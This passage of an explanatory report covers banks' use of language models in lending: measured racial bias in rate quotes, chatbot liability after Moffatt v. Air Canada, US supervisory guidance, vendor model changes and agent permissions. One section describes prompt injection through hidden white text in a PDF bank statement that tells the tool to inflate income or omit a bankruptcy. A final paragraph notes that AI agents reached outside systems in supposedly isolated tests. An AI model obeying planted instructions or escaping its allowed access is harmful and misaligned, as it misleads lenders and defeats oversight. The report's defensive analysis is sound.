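| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 | 26% |

For comparison, a 2022 study by Popick found a gap of about 6.5 basis points in actual mortgage lending between borrowers with similar finances. Four of the five models produced a larger gap when the prompt stated race, and three did when it named a university. A gap of 32 basis points would add about $900 in first-year interest on a $285,000 mortgage, the average size in the simulation.

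The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Given only a credit score and the applicant's race, Command R quoted Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower than white applicants, but with the fuller application it quoted them rates 23 basis points higher. With the short prompt, telling Mistral that it was a white loan officer produced a gap of 31 basis points against Black applicants, while telling it that it was a Black loan officer produced a gap of 37 in their favour. A sensible credit model would not change an applicant's rate because of the loan officer's race. A bank therefore can't assume that a language model's test results will hold after someone edits the prompt.

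The models in the study are now more than two years old, and newer ones might do better or worse. The two universities differ in religion and location as well as race, so race may not explain all of the university gap. The test also could not show whether either rate matched the applicant's risk. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model decide alone, and present the experiment as a worst case.

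The method is still useful to a bank because it needs no repayment data. Staff can change one detail that should not matter, leave everything else alone and compare the model's answers within hours. They can repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

Removing a gap is harder than finding one. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations, which reduced the gaps by a third on average and by up to 70 percent. This requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have. The researchers also doubt that telling a model to be fair is enough, because this may hide the bias in tested cases without removing it elsewhere.

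### What a chatbot's answer can cost

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel.

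Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

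This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind American courts. The case may not have involved generative AI, since the conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology. A link to the correct policy did not protect the airline from a customer who believed the chatbot's answer, although the same kind of link helps a loan officer check a memo.

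A bank's exposure can be larger because the same mistake may reach many people. Suppose a chatbot draws on an outdated page and quotes 9.9 percent on a loan for which the bank charges 12 percent. On our applicant's $10,000 loan, the difference is about $10 a month, or $358 over three years. If 2,000 borrowers with the same loan relied on the quote and the bank fully compensated them, it would pay about $716,000.

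US law also prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices towards consumers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes how the OCC now treats a chatbot's invented statements about fees, rates or account status as a compliance problem that may fall under this prohibition. After such a mistake, a bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess each person's loss and have someone independent confirm that this work is complete. It can do this only if it has kept the conversations and recorded which version of the chatbot produced them.

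A chatbot can also create a legal duty for the bank by discouraging someone. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a question becomes an application if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides to decline and tells her so. If a visitor types in her income and debts and the chatbot replies that the bank would refuse her, the bank may owe her an adverse action notice for an application its lending staff don't know about.

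Testing before launch helps, but less than it does for a credit model. If staff ask the chatbot 500 typical questions and every answer is correct, they can be about 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than 0.6 percent of such questions wrong. At 100,000 answers a month, an error rate just below that would still mean nearly 600 mistakes, and customers will ask questions that the test didn't cover. For rates and fees, the bank can reduce the risk by having the chatbot display figures directly from the current price list instead of composing them.

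### US guidance on generative tools

SR 26-2, the model-risk guidance of April 2026, covers the bank's credit model but neither of its language tools. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI carries out tasks, such as sending messages or changing records, with little supervision. The agencies still expect a bank to use its own risk management to decide what controls generative and agentic tools need. The OCC (2026) added in its bulletin announcing the guidance that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of these systems.

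Because of the exclusion, the guidance applies if a tree model estimates our applicant's PD but not if a language model produces the same figure. This is odd, because the bank would have more reason to worry about the language model's estimate.

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence and does not imply that the systems are unusually powerful. The OCC prepared the text with help from such a system, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it, much as a credit officer is supposed to do with a drafted memo.

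Examiners are to judge a system mainly by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The OCC points out that a simple agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Its illustrative ratings place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers. AI-assisted underwriting and messages that agents send to customers are both in the second-highest tier, according to Legal 500. Treating every internal tool as low-risk and every public tool as high-risk would therefore conflict with the OCC's approach.

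Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements. The framework also doesn't guide examiners at the other agencies. In October, however, a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), said the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were asking banks how they limit, approve, audit and shut down AI agents. An earlier Reuters report, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, described examiners asking banks to map their use of AI in lending.

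### Documents that contain instructions

Borrowers can influence even an internal underwriting tool, because they write or supply much of what it reads. For example, an applicant could add white text to a PDF bank statement telling the software to report her monthly income as $9,000. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but a language model that reads the PDF's underlying text might follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

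Applicants can also lie to credit models, but a false income in a fixed field changes one input, and the model still returns a probability of default. An instruction hidden in a document could alter several extracted fields or make the tool omit a bankruptcy from its summary. The bank can reduce this risk by converting documents into images, so that the tool reads only what a person would see, and by confirming important figures with an employer or another independent source. It should also give the tool only the permissions it needs to read documents.

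### Vendors, versions and unapproved tools

A language model can be as fixed as a credit model. Cook and Kazinnik ran open models on their own computers with randomness turned off, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. A bank could do the same. Most of the uncertainty about model versions arises when a bank rents a model that its vendor can change.

The bank may not notice that a vendor has introduced AI. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* cites a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that an existing supplier can add AI features or switch the underlying model under a contract written before those features existed. Staff can also bypass the contract by pasting a borrower's accounts into a tool the bank never approved. If a bank claims to use no AI, state examiners may therefore ask for its software inventory and records of recent changes, according to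 PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*.

A change to the extraction tool can also distort the credit model's estimates, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose a vendor's update makes the tool count overtime as regular pay. Recorded incomes rise, estimated default probabilities fall, and the bank approves people it would have refused a week earlier. A back-test would eventually show more defaults than predicted, and analysts might spend months looking for the fault in the credit model.

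*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, says that validating a tool once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates or prompts. The bank can keep a few hundred files with known answers and rerun them after every change. It also needs to know when changes happen, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests contract terms that require vendors to report material changes and define who pays for errors.

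Those contract terms may become more important. US agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, which they say banks have often applied too broadly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the new text would let banks accept some remaining risk when reducing it is impractical. Banks could then avoid investigating low-risk suppliers, such as an office-furniture company, but a small bank might also use the text to justify knowing very little about the model that reads its customers' payslips.

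### Fluent drafts

An internal tool is safer than a chatbot only if the employee who uses it stops mistakes before they affect a customer. Polished writing makes mistakes harder to notice. A clerk can see that a payslip is badly scanned and look again, but a language model may turn the same scan into a tidy sentence stating that the applicant earns $5,000 a month.

The bank can preserve the warning by having the tool mark unclear figures and show the relevant part of the scan beside each one. It can also plant errors in some drafts to measure whether staff are checking, as in the earlier test of underwriters. If staff find 9 of 10 planted errors in the first month and 4 of 10 in the sixth, they have probably begun to trust the drafts, and the bank should no longer treat their approval as much of a safeguard.

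### Agents that connect the systems

An agent can remove the employee from the process altogether. Suppose the bank lets one read a payslip, update the applicant's income, rerun her score and email her an offer. If the agent misreads the payslip, she receives an offer based on the wrong income within seconds, before anyone at the bank has seen the error. This can happen even if the credit model works correctly.

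Customers may also use AI agents. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that US lawmakers worry about outside agents taking unauthorised actions in people's bank accounts. If such an agent applies for a loan on our applicant's behalf and overstates her income, the bank will have to work out whether she knew about the overstatement.

In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems, so a bank should not rely only on instructions to limit what an agent can do. It can also restrict the agent's permissions. The agent that reads payslips could have no access to email and no permission to change files. It would propose the new income, and a clerk would check it against the payslip before the bank calculated a score or sent an offer.
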